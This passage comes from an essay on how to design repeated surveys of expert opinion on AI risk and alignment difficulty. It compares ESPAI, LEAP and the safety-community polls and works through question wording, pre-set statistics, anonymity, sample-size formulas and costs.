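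Some people will reject the premise of a described scenario, as Dietterich did when he declined ESPAI. The organisers should offer the answer "I don't accept this scenario" and publish the share who choose it, rather than forcing these people to give a number or losing their responses. Scenario questions should also ask respondents for their own probability, whereas LEAP's asks them to forecast how a panel will vote.

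Facts can change while a survey is open. In its spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members to forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The best result at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a more capable Anthropic model to its results. Anyone who answered after that had different information from those who answered in April. Recording when each person replied would let an analyst compare the two groups.

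AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they take the survey. The organisers of a new survey should do the same with people from every stratum, since an alignment specialist, a company engineer and a critic may each understand "intentions" differently.

Replacing the old questions all at once would break the only series that exists. The organisers could instead randomly give half of each stratum the Russell question and half the new one for several years. Suppose 700 people answer each version, and 57% of one group call alignment harder than other problems while 48% of the other give answers that imply the same. The nine-point gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points, and that uncertainty carries into every later comparison of the two series. Three years of overlap at that sample size would reduce it to about 1.5 points, but only if the gap stays constant. Gaps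 between ESPAI's own wordings have changed size from round to round, so the organisers should check whether this one is stable before they drop the old version.

### Choosing the statistics before seeing the answers

An analyst who sees the answers first can choose, even without meaning to, the statistic that shows the clearest trend. This is a risk for these surveys because reasonable methods give different results. Adamczewski rated the four main changes he made when reanalysing ESPAI's 2023 forecasts. Using the median forecast instead of the average had a large effect on the combined curve, but his confidence that this was an improvement was "very low". He had high confidence that fitting more flexible curves was an improvement, but it made hardly any difference.

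Before each wave, the organisers should publish the exact statistics they will report for each stratum. For probabilities of catastrophe, these could be the median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, the share who answer 10% or more, the share who answer zero, and the spread in log-odds among everyone else. The organisers should also publish their rules for removing respondents, so that they decide how to treat people invited by mistake before seeing their answers.

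Publishing the 25th and 75th percentiles would reveal disagreements that a median hides. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an example from LEAP, which asked experts how likely it is that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

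Outsiders can check all this only if the organisers release individual answers, as AI Impacts has done for ESPAI along with analysis code. This is harder with small strata because respondents are easier to identify. In a group of 32 company employees, a file that lists each person's employer, country of first degree and year of first publication would identify nearly everyone. Participants in the Delphi study rated the risks anonymously, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* prints many of their names and employers, and IDM reports that two of them work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. If a public file gave the employer for each answer, readers could narrow the bank employees' answers to two people. The organisers could publish broad categories and let approved analysts use the full file on a secure computer.

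Experts may also give safer answers if their colleagues can identify them, which would narrow the spread even if nobody had changed their mind. One reader of Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* guessed that publicity had selected for lower estimates elsewhere, and that knowing he ran the survey had influenced some respondents. The organisers can test for herding towards a published median by showing last year's results to a randomly chosen half of the panel before they answer. If that half's answers are closer to last year's median than the other half's, the difference measures the herding.

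### How many people must answer

The number of people needed depends on how small a change the organisers want to detect. Statisticians usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the conventional 5% significance level, which requires the change to be 2.8 times its standard error. For the averages of two separate samples:

people needed in each wave = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ change)²

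If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the organisers need about 1,570 people in each wave to detect a two-point rise, about the size of ESPAI's between 2023 and 2024 (2 × (2.8 × 20 ÷ 2)² = 1,568).

A panel needs fewer people than separate samples do, because it compares each person with themselves. The variance of the difference is multiplied by one minus the correlation between a person's two answers. With a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls from 1,570 to 470 people who answer both times. If a third of members leave between the waves, the organisers must start with about 700.

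Changes in disagreement take a different formula. When answers follow a roughly normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve:

people needed in each wave = (2.8 ÷ proportional change in the standard deviation)²

Detecting a 10% change in the spread of answers takes about 780 people in each of two separate waves. With 300 in each, the organisers could reliably detect only a change of about 16% or more. Surveying the same people in both waves helps less here than it does with averages, because the reduction in sample size depends on the square of the correlation between their two sets of answers. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number needed by 49%, from 780 to about 400.

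People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe don't follow a bell curve, because a few people give very large answers. Kurtosis measures the weight of such extremes. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the number of people needed is proportional to kurtosis minus one. The answers of the nine hypothetical researchers in the first section, which ran from 0% to 80%, have a kurtosis of 5.5. A survey with answers like these would need about 2.3 times as many people (4.5 ÷ 2) as one whose answers followed a bell curve.

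| Change to detect | Two separate samples, each wave | Panel, people who answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 2 points (standard deviation 20) | 1,570 | 470 |
| Share at 10% or above changes by 5 points, from near half | 1,570 | 790 |
| Standard deviation changes by 10%, bell-shaped answers | 780 | 400 |
| Standard deviation changes by 10%, lopsided answers | 1,770 | – |

The panel column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a person's underlying opinions in the two waves. The panel's advantage is smaller for the share than for the mean, because only people who cross the 10% line change the share, and some of those near the line will cross it in either direction by chance.

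These numbers apply to each stratum separately. There are enough conference authors to meet them, but there may not be 780 alignment specialists to ask. For a small group, the organisers should aim for a high response rate, since answers from 300 of 400 specialists leave only 100 opinions unknown. The calculations also assume that opinion doesn't affect who replies, and a slight correlation between the two can make thousands of answers no more accurate than a random sample of a few dozen. Past about 1,500 answers, money is better spent on following up with nonrespondents than on a larger first sample.

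### How the existing surveys compare

The table compares ESPAI and LEAP with the two polls of the safety community, Bensinger's from 2021 and the Summit on Existential Security's from 2026.

| Requirement | ESPAI | LEAP | Safety-community polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition of the population, with a list | Yes, recent authors at named venues | Yes, lists for four groups, plus people whom others recommended | Partly: known recipients in 2021, a guest list in 2026 |
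| Fixed strata | No, one population | Partly: no strata for alignment specialists or critics | No |
| Frontier-company staff | Few | 20 people at five leading companies | Some in 2021 |
| Same people questioned again | No | Yes, about once a month | No |
| New people from updated lists | Yes, a new sample each round | No published programme | No |
| Evidence about nonrespondents | Partly: backgrounds | Partly: backgrounds and ties to Effective Altruism | No |
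| Question on alignment difficulty | Partly: relative to other problems in AI | None published | No, chance of catastrophe only |
| Same wording each time | Nearly | For questions that repeat yearly | No |
| Published spread of answers | For dates, not for risk | Yes | Yes in 2026 |
| Results open to reanalysis | Individual answers for 2022 and 2023, with code | Group results | Summary results |

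ESPAI and LEAP have nearly opposite strengths, so the two teams could learn a lot by asking five identical questions in the same month, including one about alignment difficulty. Any gap between the results would come from who answered or from LEAP members' forecasting experience, not from wording or date. The safety-community polls meet these requirements least well, although an alignment stratum would need many of the same people. Their organisers could help most by keeping a proper list of the community and asking the same question every year.

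### If only some parts are affordable

The 2023 ESPAI paid its respondents about $139,000 in total. Will Aldred, who also took part in the discussion of the results, compared this with the $70,000 to $100,000 that an average in-depth project reportedly costs at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Christiano thought the cost was easy to justify because governments cite expert opinion in decisions worth trillions of dollars. Paying respondents also takes work, and Grace complains in the methods FAQ about having to send $50 to each of 2,000 people across many countries and banking systems.

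A better design need not cost more than the 2023 round did. AI Impacts could invite a random half of its list, which would cost $50,000 if 1,000 people replied at $50 each. It could also write again to the 1,580 people whose answers it analysed in 2024. If 30% replied, somewhat more than the 24% who answered Zhang and colleagues again after three years, that would add about 470 answers and cost $24,000. Finally, it could offer $200 each to 400 nonrespondents, which would cost $40,000 if half accepted. The total would be about $114,000. The organisers would get fewer answers than in 2023, but they would have the 470 repeat answers needed to detect a two-point change in the mean, and their first direct evidence about people who ignored the invitation.

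In a small field, survey fatigue is a more serious constraint than money. LEAP already takes nearly nine hours of each member's time a year, and a second panel that took as long would lose people quickly. A yearly 15-minute questionnaire is a lighter burden. Organisers could also share one list and divide it at random, as AI Impacts did in 2022 when another survey was using the same pool, so that no researcher receives several invitations in one season. Random division also means that differences between the surveys' results can't come from differences in the people invited.

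AI Impacts could make several of the improvements with staff time alone, by defining its strata, publishing its planned statistics and recalculating earlier results for authors from the original venues. The questions about difficulty should come next, because they take each respondent only a few minutes and without them the survey would still not measure what people want to know about alignment.

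Which of the remaining parts should come first depends on the purpose of the measure. An organisation that wants to know whether researchers are changing their minds should first pay to survey earlier respondents again. One that wants to know how worried the field is at a given moment should first pay to follow up with nonrespondents. Access to company staff is very valuable but can't be bought. Until the companies agree, the organisers should print "no data" for that stratum instead of filling it with volunteers.

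The organisers should collect a first set of answers to the new questions soon, even from a modest sample, and ask each person for permission to contact them again. Analysts can change weights and statistics years later if the organisers keep the individual answers, but they can't recover in 2030 what researchers thought in 2026 by asking them then, because people's memories of their own past forecasts are unreliable.
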